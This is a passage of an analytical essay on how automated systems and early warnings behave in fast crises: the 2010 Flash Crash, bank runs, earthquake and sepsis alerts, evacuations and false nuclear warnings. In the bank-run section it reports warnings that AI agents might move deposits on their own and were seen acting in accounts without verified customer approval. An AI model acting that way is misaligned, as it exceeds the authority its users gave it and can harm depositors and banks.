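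Orders to sell at whatever price was available then met stub quotes, token offers, some as low as a penny, that market makers post only because the rules oblige them to quote a price. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) recounts that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their starting prices. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed, but anyone who had sold at half price bore the loss because the price had not moved far enough for the trade to be cancelled.

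The regulators concluded that the danger came from many firms withdrawing at once, each under its own precautionary rule. A single firm that paused to check its data would have done no harm. The firms did not need to imitate each other, since they were all watching the same falling prices.

### What the selling rule left out

The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale had lasted. The same company had sold a similar amount within the previous year, using manual trading and several programs that considered price, time and volume. That earlier sale took more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts, while the program on 6 May sold as many in about 20 minutes.

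A rule based on volume works only if a busy market can absorb more, which isn't true when fast firms are passing the same contracts back and forth.

The program also reacted to its own sales, but those could not have driven the acceleration alone. Selling 100 contracts added 100 to the volume, which led the program to sell only nine more a minute later. For this feedback to make its sales grow, each contract sold had to set off more than ten contracts of trading among other traders, since 9% of eleven is about one. Fast firms can generate that much trading. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings.

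The CME disputed that the order mattered so much. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange said that the seller accounted for less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes and that it sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising. The regulators' figures support the second point. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause (2,700 a minute) and about 40,000 in the six minutes after it (6,700 a minute). The price rose despite the faster selling, so the selling cannot explain the crash unless buyers also disappeared.

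The CME's first point is weaker because total volume included contracts that changed hands again within seconds. A more useful comparison includes only traders who bought or sold to hold a position. According to the regulators, these sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while these buyers bought about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000 sales, the two sides would have roughly balanced. This is only a rough test, since some of the buyers probably came in because the price had dropped.

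### Did fast traders cause the fall?

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. It classifies 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. Those 16 took part in about 34% of trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

These traders could not have absorbed the order. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Together the two groups could take on about 6,000 contracts, but long-term sellers sold 30,000 more than long-term buyers bought. Arbitrageurs bought most of the rest, which spread the fall to New York.

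Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how the fast traders' holdings changed from second to second as the price moved, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the earlier days. The market makers' behaviour did change, but they kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause, whereas the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before it.

Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded in *The Flash Crash*, an early draft of the same research, that fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The final version is more restrained but compatible with the draft. A firm that sells whenever its holdings reach a limit does so on quiet days and in panics alike. On a quiet day someone else buys, but at 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts left, so even modest sales could push the price a long way.

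The American government later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether such orders, placed far from the current price, had moved prices on a sample of days. They found almost no effect and considered it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They concluded that the regulators' account, in which a badly executed order hit an unsettled market, was enough to explain the crash.

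In one simulation, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who take up existing offers to slower traders who buy based on their judgement of value. High traffic alone did not cause a crash on 9 August 2011, when the CME handled more messages than on any previous day and the price followed a path much like that of 6 May 2010, without the collapse. This is only one comparison, but it counts against the idea that speed alone is enough to cause a crash.

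Others blame the crash on trading being split among many exchanges. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, find suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, leaving the large seller to depend on buyers in a single market. Research described in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, similarly found that prices of the same share on different exchanges diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. In this account, tight links between markets had been protective because they spread a large sale over many buyers, and the fall became severe once those links failed.

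### What ended the fall

Many traders leave stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. The CME's safeguard halts trading when a chain of such orders would push the E-mini down more than six index points, a little over half a percent. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt, and an auction then sets the first new price. The halt lasted five seconds, hardly enough for a person to read a screen, so it mainly gave programs time to place new orders.

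The regulators and the CME credited the pause with the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they call preliminary. Around the start of the crash, the public feed of share trades began to carry older and older SPY prices as if they were current. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed started to label those trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Firms may have pulled out because their sources disagreed and returned once they could tell which prices were old. Both explanations may be right, because the pause may have allowed the feed to correct itself. The regulators did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash.

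The recovery was quick but incomplete. According to Aldrich and colleagues, the E-mini returned to its pre-crash price at 2:55, less than ten minutes after the pause; the regulators say it had nearly done so by 3:08. The gap between the best buying and selling prices soon narrowed to normal, but according to FIA, a futures industry body, the number of contracts on offer near those prices stayed much lower than before. The main indices closed down about 3%.

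### Crashes with other causes

The 2010 program did what its users had told it to do, but on 2 May 2022 the instruction itself was a mistake. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. According to The Trade's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*, the trader had typed the value into the field for the number of units. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let $189 billion through to a program designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

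Stockholm's main index fell as much as 8% in five minutes, according to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*, and European shares briefly lost €300 billion in value, more than 200 times what Citigroup sold. The fall was so large partly because London was closed for a holiday and few people were trading. John Plassard of the bank Mirabaud also thought the first sales had set off other firms' algorithms and stop orders. Less than two hours later, the Stockholm index was down only 1.2%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday thinned trading* (2022). British regulators fined Citigroup about £61 million in total, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) lists a breach of its rule on controls for algorithmic trading.

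False news can have the same effect as a false order. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. American share indices fell about 1% within minutes and recovered just as fast once the agency and the White House denied the report. Many trading programs process news automatically, so one false sentence reached all of them at once, as the false comments did in Ross and colleagues' simulated market.

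The sell-off of August 2024 played out over days. Many investors had borrowed yen cheaply to buy assets elsewhere. The yen rose after the Bank of Japan raised interest rates on 31 July and weak American employment figures followed. This made the loans more expensive to repay, and investors sold assets to pay them back. On 5 August Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4%, its worst day since 1987. It rose about 10% the next day, and on 7 August a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan promised not to raise rates while markets were unstable.

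The same episode shows how a shared measurement can mislead. The VIX, an index of expected volatility in American shares that many funds use to decide how much risk to take, jumped above 65 before trading opened in New York. Much of the jump came from dealers quoting very wide gaps between buying and selling prices for the options used to calculate the index, at a time when few people were trading them. The index closed below 40. A fund that automatically cut its holdings in response to the morning figure would have been reacting largely to a measurement error.

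On 10 October 2025, a fall in cryptocurrency prices set off automatic selling by the exchanges' software. Cryptocurrency traders often borrow many times the money they put in, and when a position loses too much, the exchange closes it without anyone having to decide to sell. President Trump's threat of a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods lowered prices that day and triggered the first closures. Those sales lowered prices further and triggered more. Exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions within a day, by the count of the data firm CoinGlass. Bitcoin fell from more than $120,000 to about $105,000, and many smaller coins briefly lost over half their value. No rule required trading to stop, and the cascade slowed as the exchanges ran out of heavily indebted positions to close.

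Bouveret, Haferkorn and colleagues (2022), economists at the European Union's markets regulator and the Bank of Italy, report that flash events became more common over the preceding decade. Markets also became more automated over that period, but this doesn't establish that automation caused the increase. In August 2024 the borrowing mattered more than trading speed, and in 2022 the initial cause was a typing error.

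### Ordinary days

On most days, fast automated trading lowers the cost of trading. This is hard to prove because traders may simply use algorithms more for shares that are already easy to trade. In 2011 Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld got around the problem by studying a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange began publishing its best prices automatically, for a few groups of shares at a time, which made those shares easier for programs to trade. They compared shares that had the new system with those still waiting for it, and found that it increased algorithmic trading, narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies, and made the quoted prices more informative. The benefit for small companies was unclear.

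High-frequency traders often offer the best price in American shares, but they supply only about a quarter as much depth as other traders. This fits the E-mini records. A firm that never holds more than a few thousand contracts can offer an excellent price to someone selling ten, because it will resell them within seconds, but it can do little for someone selling 75,000.

The E-mini records give more ambiguous evidence about pricing. On the three ordinary days, when the fast traders were buying in a given second, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for at least 20 more. The fast traders may have brought new information into the price, but Kirilenko and colleagues think the pattern also fits sniping, in which a fast trader buys from a slower one who hasn't yet had time to raise the price. Sniping earns the fast trader a profit and gives slower traders a reason to offer fewer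 contracts.

Fast traders can steady prices in small crashes too. FCA researchers studied a large sample of very brief crashes and jumps in British shares, using data on all orders and trades on the main exchanges. Large investment banks traded aggressively in the direction of the move, while high-frequency traders traded against it, at least at first. The FCA found a similar pattern in the fall of the pound in October 2016.

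These results are compatible because the fast firms trade against small price moves, which are the most common kind, and stop when their holdings reach a limit. Their contribution to aggregate gain is corrective but capped, so a market that looks heavily stabilised on ordinary days can have almost no correction left after a few minutes of one-sided selling. Data from ordinary days cannot show where the cap lies.

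### Bank runs

On 9 March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology start-ups, asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. If the requests came in over ten hours, that was about $4 billion an hour. Depositors had queued another $100 billion in withdrawals for the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

Earlier runs on big American banks were much slower than the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Continental Illinois lost roughly 30% of its deposits and other funding over about ten days in May 1984. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost about $17 billion, or around 9% of its deposits, over about ten days in September 2008. As a share of deposits, Silicon Valley Bank's one-day loss was more than 25 times Washington Mutual's average daily loss.

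Online banking made this possible, but it doesn't explain all of the difference, since Washington Mutual's customers could also move money online. About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance, so most customers stood to lose money if they stayed. Many were also start-ups funded by the same venture capital firms, some of which told their companies to withdraw their money. A few common advisers could therefore reach a large share of the depositors within hours, without needing an AI model.

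The run was also too fast for the bank to defend itself. The bank tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, but could not move enough assets into place as security before the day ended. Three days after the run began, the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits and the Federal Reserve offered new loans to other banks, which slowed withdrawals elsewhere.

The failure also shows a limit of Danielsson and Uthemann's model of a run, in which people who try to leave but fail still support the system because their money stays in. At Silicon Valley Bank, about 70% of the money that depositors tried to withdraw never left, but this did not help the bank. Regulators could see from the queued withdrawals that it could not open the next day. Delay helps only if someone uses the time, as the authorities did when they took one night to decide to close the bank.

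Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, has since argued that supervisors are also too slow. In his last week as the Fed's head of supervision, he said they needed real-time data on deposit movements and enough history to tell whether an outflow was unusual, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr says supervisors need more data on deposit flows*.

On 16 November 2026, Barr warned in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026) that AI agents managing people's accounts might notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or a sign of trouble at a bank, and move deposits on their own before banks and regulators could respond. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, he thought a run might take only minutes.

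Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and can pay out $15 billion at once. If AI agents control 10% of the deposits and withdraw it all together, the bank survives the first hour. If they control 20%, it runs out of cash unless it can borrow within minutes. The bank may survive even with 20% if the agents act on different signals, or on the same one at different times. The danger depends on the share of deposits that agents control and how alike the agents are. Speed also matters because a faster run leaves the bank less time to borrow.

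Agents currently seem to control very little. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and customers' inertia stand in the way of agents such as Meta's Muse emptying banks any time soon. This inertia gives banks a steady source of funds, because people leave money in low-interest accounts when moving it is a nuisance. An agent could remove some of this inertia, even without a panic, by looking for better rates every day and moving money to get them.

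Barr said in his speech that large banks had reported agents trying to act in customers' accounts without any way to verify that the customer had approved, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). So customers, or their software, are already trying this, and the banks can detect at least some of the attempts. The number that go unnoticed is unknown.

### How far trading firms let AI act alone

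For decades, programs have traded without a person approving each order. The 2010 program was one of them, and its users left every later decision to a rule with a single input. A language-model agent, by contrast, could read the news, judge what it means and change its own strategy.

Few firms seem to let AI trade autonomously yet. Breeden said they keep autonomous AI mostly to lower-risk tasks, but that this could change quickly. Her source was a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, which gives practitioners' own view of how they use AI. In November, Barr also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. The warnings that he and Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England gave that month therefore describe a market that doesn't exist yet, and much of the evidence for them comes from simulated AI traders. Barr was particularly concerned about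 monoculture, in which one flaw or one manipulated input could disrupt the whole market.

Nobody appears to have traced a market crash or a bank run to language-model agents. Automated systems following fixed rules did the selling in the crashes of 2010, 2022 and 2025, and people used phones and laptops to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank. Huxiu's analysis of the Chinese sell-off of July 2026 does not attribute any of it to language models.

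If an AI agent contributed to a crash, its role might be hard to find. Aldrich and colleagues had every order in the E-mini market, timed to the millisecond, and still could not establish why buyers withdrew, because they had no access to the firms' programs. An investigator who obtained the code of a fixed program could at least rerun it on the day's data. A language model may give a different answer the second time, so an investigator would also need any records the firm had kept of the agent's instructions, inputs and replies.

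## Records of public and medical alerts

Public and medical alerts are a cleaner test than markets of whether faster detection helps, because reacting to a warning does not worsen the earthquake or storm. The records also show how much of the time gained is lost before anyone acts.

### How a warning outruns an earthquake

An earthquake sends out fast primary waves, which do little harm, and slower secondary waves, which cause most of the shaking. The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela’s quakes* (2026) gives their speeds as about four miles a second and roughly half that. If a system sends its alert eight seconds after the fault starts to slip, the secondary waves have already travelled 16 miles. People within that distance, who often face the worst shaking, feel it before the alert arrives. Someone 60 miles away gets about 22 seconds of warning, and someone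 200 miles away gets a minute and a half.

*Android Earthquake Alerts* (2025), by Google engineer Marc Stogaitis, explains how a network of phones detects an earthquake's first, or primary, waves. A phone lying still senses the waves and sends Google's servers a signal with its rough location. If many nearby phones report shaking, the servers estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude and alert phones in the affected area. The milder alert warns of light shaking, while the stronger "Take Action" alert fills the screen and sounds an alarm even on a silenced phone.

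The United States Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, which does the same job for the West Coast with seismometers in the ground. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) analyses the system's response to a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off northern California in December 2024.

| Earthquake | System | Time to first alert or estimate | Warning before the shaking | Alerts |
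|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, November 2023, magnitude 6.7 | Phones | 18.3 seconds | Up to 15 seconds near the epicentre, up to a minute farther out | Nearly 2.5 million |
| Nepal, November 2023, magnitude 5.7 | Phones | 15.6 seconds | 10–60 seconds | Over 10 million |
| California, December 2024, magnitude 7.0 | ShakeAlert | 15 seconds | At most 5–55 seconds, depending on the place | About 5 million |
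| Turkey, April 2025, magnitude 6.2 | Phones | 8.0 seconds | A few seconds to 20 seconds | Over 11 million |

The warning times in the table are for moderate or stronger shaking. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the April 2025 earthquake in Turkey, reports a median warning of 56 seconds for weak shaking, which people feel but which rarely hurts anyone. It also reports that over 16 million people were alerted and that 99% of the alerts were correct.

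The greatest gain has been in reach. About 250 million people had access to an earthquake warning system in 2019, and about 2.5 billion did by 2025, mostly because of Android phones. *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google extended the service from 98 countries and regions to more than 200 in October 2026. Many of the countries it serves could not afford a network of buried sensors.

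It is harder to establish what people gain from the seconds of warning. More than 1.5 million people answered a survey attached to the alerts. Scimex's *Android's quake detection provides early warning for a third of users* reports that 36% received the alert before they noticed any shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. The alert therefore came too late to be a warning for about half of those who answered. Yet 85% called it very helpful, as did 79% of those who felt no shaking. People seem to value being told, which is worth something, but their ratings don't measure how many injuries the alerts prevented.

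The Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026 show a limit to the benefit of faster alerts. The official death toll had reached 6,509 by late August, according to DisasterAWARE's *Venezuela's June 2026 Earthquake Doublet* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells hazard data. Most of the dead were on a narrow strip of coast crowded with concrete apartment blocks. The second, larger earthquake began about 20 km from that coast, and its rupture continued beneath it. Google's system had sent its first alerts for the earlier earthquake before the second began, and nearly 1.4 million people received the "Take Action" version. BBC Mundo's *Cómo funciona la alerta de Google que avisó a millones de personas* (2026) describes people looking at the screen, hesitating briefly and hurrying out. Half a minute may be enough to leave a ground-floor shop, but not the tenth floor of a tower with weak walls. On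 that coast, the buildings were a tighter limit than detection or coordination.

### When the estimate is too small

On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes in southern Turkey killed more than 55,000 people in that country. Google's phone-based earthquake alert system was running and underestimated both. It estimated the first at magnitude 4.5 to 4.9, but the true magnitude was 7.8. Each step in magnitude means about 32 times more energy, so the earthquake released over 20,000 times as much energy as the highest estimate implied.

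BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received the loud alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning, but Google sent only 469 of these alerts. Half a million others got the milder alert, which does not override a phone's silent setting. The earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m., when only the loud alert would have woken anyone. For the second earthquake, later that day, 8,158 phones got the loud alert.

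Google's researchers then changed the algorithm and replayed the first earthquake, and the system produced 10 million loud alerts. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew how large this earthquake was, and the next one may unfold differently. Other systems also underestimate large earthquakes at first. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* simulated how one of ShakeAlert's algorithms would have handled the same two earthquakes, and the algorithm's magnitude estimates peaked at about 6.7 and 7.3. In the December 2024 earthquake in California, ShakeAlert's first estimate was 5.6, while the true magnitude was 7.0.

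Google told the BBC in 2023 that its earthquake alert system had performed well, but outsiders waited more than two years for the details. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worries that some governments will decide they don't need their own system because Google has one. If they do, those countries will have no other estimate of an earthquake's size when Google's is wrong.

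### A warning of an earthquake that never happened

ShakeAlert made the opposite error on 4 December 2025, when it announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The warning went out through the government's emergency messages, a phone app and the phones' own operating systems, and officials cancelled it quickly. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations, told KQED that it was the first "through and through" false alert.

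The system had treated readings from five seismometers as agreement that the ground was shaking. USGS (2026) traced three of the readings to faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth to a broken seismometer and the fifth to local noise in a city. The software had safeguards against such signals, but they were not enough. Because one fault had produced three of the readings, the five readings came from only three independent sources. If five independent stations each gave a false reading in one hour out of a thousand, all five would do so in the same hour about once in a million billion hours. With three independent sources, this would happen about once in a billion hours. Real stations in noisy places misfire more often, but the comparison shows how much protection a shared communications fault can remove without anyone noticing.

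*Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that 94 of the 95 events that the system rated strong enough for a public alert between October 2019 and September 2023 were real earthquakes, which is a fairly good record. Google's system has also sent a false alarm, in Brazil, for which the company apologised in February 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *How Some Venezuelans’ Smartphones Warned of Quake* (2026). The harm was small because people could go back indoors.

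*Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities* describes a rule that limits the damage from early mistakes by confining alerts to within 100 km of the epicentre for the first five seconds after detection. People nearby need the warning immediately, but people farther away lose little by waiting, and the system has much more data by the time their alert is due. This handles the trade-off between speed and false alarms better than one threshold for everybody.

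A shared estimate can mislead experts as well as the public. For weeks after the Venezuelan earthquakes, USGS placed the larger one inland, and other analysts used that location. DisasterAWARE's first article attributed the deaths mainly to soft coastal soil, because the coast seemed to be 180 km from the epicentre. Its staff rewrote the article after USGS moved the epicentre to the coast. USGS's own estimate of deaths was also based on the old location.

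### The last few seconds

Detection is no longer ShakeAlert's slowest step. USGS detects the earthquake and publishes the warning, but other organisations deliver it, at different speeds. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* reports that the government's emergency messages often arrived after the shaking started, some more than five seconds late, while apps generally delivered theirs in under five seconds.

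Saunders and Wald (2025), in *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance*, compared public reports of warnings in six Californian earthquakes with the times ShakeAlert issued them. The reports showed many more short, late and missing warnings than the issue times implied. Detecting an earthquake another second sooner helps someone 20 miles from the fault, but faster delivery to phones, which USGS does not control, would help many Californians more.

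### Hospital alerts

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It needs antibiotics quickly, but its early signs are easy to miss on a busy ward. Hospitals therefore use software that continuously monitors patients' records and alerts staff. The problem is similar to the one with earthquake warnings, but the time available is hours rather than seconds.

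The best-known success is TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which its developers tested in five American hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in the 2022 study, the share of patients who died in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the relative drop as 18.7%.

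The study did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response, which weakens this result. A well-staffed ward may both answer alerts promptly and treat patients better in other ways, so staffing may explain some of the difference in deaths. The study measures the value of answering an alert quickly more than the value of having the alert.

Another widely used product, the Epic Sepsis Model, did much worse when independent researchers checked it. It caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. The second figure is low in large part because any detector of a rare condition checks many people who don't have it, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alerts.

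If 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis and the model catches a third of them, it catches about 23. If 12% of its alerts are correct, it raises about 190 in total, so about 167 are for patients without sepsis, or 18% of the 930 who don't have it. On a ward where only 10 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the same model still wrongly flags 18% of the others, about 178 people, but catches only about three real cases. Fewer than 2% of its alerts are correct there because sepsis is rarer.

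The share of alerts that are correct depends on the share of patients who have the condition (p), the share of cases the detector catches (s), and the share of unaffected patients it flags (f).

share of alerts that are right = s × p ÷ [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

The table compares that weak detector with an imaginary good one, which catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags only 5% of other patients.

| Patients with the condition | Weak detector: alerts per 1,000 patients | Share right | Good detector: alerts per 1,000 patients | Share right |
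|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 191 | 12% | 110 | 58% |
| 1% | 182 | 1.8% | 59 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 180 | 0.2% | 51 | 1.8% |

When only one patient in a hundred has the condition, more than four in five alerts from even the good detector are false. That can be acceptable if a nurse can check each alert in two minutes, but it is dangerous if each alert starts a course of strong antibiotics.

Staff who get mostly false alerts stop responding to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chaired the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that some clinicians were switching off alerts "without even acknowledging it". Clinicians evaluated almost 90% of TREWS alerts, according to its developers, compared with 6–45% for most systems. A higher response rate can matter more than a better algorithm. If a detector flags 80% of cases but staff respond to only 30% of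 alerts, 24% of patients get help. If it flags half the cases and staff respond to 90% of alerts, 45% get help.

### Newer trials

In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched for studies in which clinicians received an AI's output while they could still treat the patient. Nine studies qualified, out of 438 distinct records. Care consistently became faster or more thorough. Four of the studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those four did not assign the AI at random.

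The alert systems that improved care had usually made someone responsible for responding. In 19 American hospitals, nurses at a remote centre reviewed the scores every hour, and deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than in hospitals that had not yet adopted the system. In a randomised study in an emergency department where the alert also went to a pharmacist, patients with sepsis got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0.

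Two large randomised trials outside that review provide stronger evidence on deaths. NEJM Journal Watch describes one, covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, that used a machine-learning program to analyse nurses' entries in patients' records. In the units with the program, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, against 0.95% in the others, or about one fewer death per 250 patients. The program detects concerns that staff already partly have, since nurses check on patients and write notes more often when they are worried about them.

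The other trial used no machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) tested simple electronic sepsis alerts in 45 Saudi wards, switching them on a few wards at a time in random order. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alerts. If a simple rule can achieve that, part of the benefit probably comes from making someone check the patient, and hospitals can get that part without waiting for a better model.

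A 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals found that deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals adopted an AI early warning system, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. The hospitals also trained staff and sent the alerts automatically to rapid response teams. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the study, credits the "partnership around the algorithm" in Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Because the study compared deaths before and after the change, it cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the training and automatic alerts, or rule out that deaths were falling anyway. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 patients in English hospitals, found that deaths were 5–12% less likely after the hospitals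 introduced sepsis screening tools, but once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the fall was significant in only two of three hospital groups.

In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) ran a trial of software that uses language models to read patients' records and tell doctors soon afterwards whether their care met the US government's sepsis standard. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, but the trial had only 301 patients, too few to detect any but a very large effect on deaths.

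### Storms and floods

Weather forecasters have days to prepare warnings, and AI has made their forecasts more accurate. In a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, Google DeepMind's cyclone model had an average error of about 165 nautical miles when predicting a storm's position five days ahead in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. The average error of the US government's main global model was about 360 nautical miles. Smaller errors let officials warn a shorter stretch of coast, which spares many people an unnecessary evacuation.

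In October 2025, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center drew on the model to predict that Tropical Storm Melissa would strengthen exceptionally fast and turn towards Jamaica. It did both, and came ashore on 28 October as a Category 5 hurricane. The forecast gave Jamaica's government time to open shelters and order people out of low-lying areas, but many residents refused to leave.

Early warning is more useful when people have already decided how to respond. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent cash to poor households in Bangladesh as soon as forecasts showed a severe flood coming. Researchers later found that these households were 36% less likely than similar ones to have gone a day without eating during the flood. The forecasts came from conventional models.

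During the central Texas flood of 4 July 2025, the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for Kerr County at 1:14 a.m. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked the sheriff's dispatcher to send the county's own phone alert, and the dispatcher answered that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received that alert more than an hour later. Over 130 people died in the region. An earlier forecast would have given officials more time, but hours were lost between the Weather Service's warning and the county's alert.

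### One message to everybody

Hawaii's emergency agency had the opposite weakness in 2018, because one person could send an alert to the whole state without a colleague's approval. On 13 January a supervisor started an unannounced drill, and an officer on duty mistook it for a real attack. At 8:07 a.m. he sent an alert saying that a ballistic missile was heading for Hawaii and that this was not a drill.

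State officials confirmed with the US military within about three minutes that there was no missile, but the correction did not reach phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Nobody had prepared a message for withdrawing a false alarm, and staff spent part of the time finding out whether they needed federal permission to send one. So many people were phoning that the lines jammed, which made it harder for residents to reach the emergency services and for officials to reach each other. A cancellation message written in advance, and one person with authority to send it, would have saved most of the 35 minutes between confirmation and correction. A faster detector would not have shortened that delay. The state afterwards required two people to approve an alert, the kind of rule that held up the warning in Kerr County. Whether such a rule is better depends on whether a false alert or a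 late one does more harm.

A true alert can also overload the resources people need to act on it. In September 2005, weeks after Hurricane Katrina, more than two million people left the Houston area ahead of Hurricane Rita. Many sat in traffic and extreme heat for most of a day. About 100 people died in the evacuation, including 23 in a bus fire, while the storm itself killed far fewer in Texas.

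Suppose a town has 12,000 cars and one road out, which carries 2,000 cars an hour. Emptying the town takes six hours however quickly the alert arrives. If everyone sets off at once, the average car spends three hours in the queue. If the town leaves in six groups of 2,000, an hour apart, the average wait is half an hour, and the last car still gets out after six hours.

Staging departures matters more when some people are in greater danger. Suppose 2,000 of the cars are on streets that will flood in two hours. If everyone leaves together in random order, only a third of those cars get out in time. If those streets go first, all of them get out within an hour. Dense traffic also carries fewer cars per hour than flowing traffic, and a 10% loss of capacity would lengthen the six-hour evacuation to six hours and 40 minutes.

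In simulations published in 2008, the geographers Xuwei Chen and Benjamin Zhan found that evacuating people in stages is not always better than having everyone leave at once. Leaving at once was best when traffic could flow freely, while staging helped where many people lived close together on a grid of streets. Holding people back also endangers them if the forecast is wrong about where the flood or fire will go, so officials need to know which areas will be in danger first.

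The other difficulty is that people may not wait their turn. Each family that leaves early lengthens the queue for those who stay, which gives them a reason to leave early too. This is the same strategic complementarity that occurs in a bank run. Many who fled Houston in 2005 lived outside the areas that officials had told to evacuate. An alert that reaches every phone at once also removes the staggering that slower word of mouth produced by accident, so the sender has to restore it by giving different streets different instructions.

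## Records of military warning and targeting systems

A government that readies its missiles gives its rival a reason to do the same, whereas fleeing a storm does not make the storm stronger. Military alerts therefore combine the false alarms of earthquake warnings with the mutual reactions of markets. Declassified records of false nuclear warnings show how these events unfolded, in places minute by minute.

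### False warnings of nuclear attack

Around 1980 the United States watched for Soviet missiles with satellites, which detect the heat of rocket engines, and with radars, which track the missiles in flight. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's backup in Maryland, and the command post of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, while radars might give only three to seven minutes' warning of one fired from a submarine near the coast.

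*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, counted 3,703 conferences on ordinary sensor events in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Officers held another 147, about two a week, on detections of possible threats to North America. Four events went to the next level, which involved senior commanders. No event had ever reached the last level, which would involve the president.

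| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | How people found out | Time taken |
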